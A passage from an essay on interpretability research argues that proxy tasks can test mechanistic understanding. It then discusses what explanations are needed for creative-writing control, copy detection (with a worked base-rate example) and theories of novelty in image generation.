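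A task can test understanding, so researchers need not make the choice that *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical blog post, calls for: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, and the two accounts of theft must make different predictions for between 50 and 150 of the 1,000 stories, given their error rates. The teams could write more such stories, then patch the heads and the features to see which account correctly predicts the changes. Success on this task would be evidence about the mechanism, whereas making the model approve of more thefts would not.

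### Choosing for creative writing

Purpose matters even more for creative writing, because people want very different things from an explanation of it. A novelist who uses a model to make a draft stranger mainly needs precise control. The model setting they adjust should change the imagery without changing the plot or doubling the length, and they should prefer the results to what a simple prompt produces. It matters little whether the explanation behind the setting is short or helps anyone predict the next sentence.

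Someone who wants to detect copying needs accurate predictions and a faithful account of where a line came from. Suppose 100 of 10,000 lines are copied, and a detector that uses the model's hidden states correctly classifies 95% of the copied lines and 95% of the original ones. It will flag 95 copied lines and 495 original ones, so only 16% of the flagged lines will be copied. To support an accusation, an investigator would also need evidence that the line depends on a particular source. They could, for example, train a similar model without that source and check whether the line becomes much less likely. The people involved also need to be able to understand the evidence.

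For understanding novelty, a short theory that predicts many new works is more useful than a method for producing them. Kamb and Ganguli's theory of image generation suits this purpose well, although it is better at explaining why image-generating networks produce new images than how a trained network does so.
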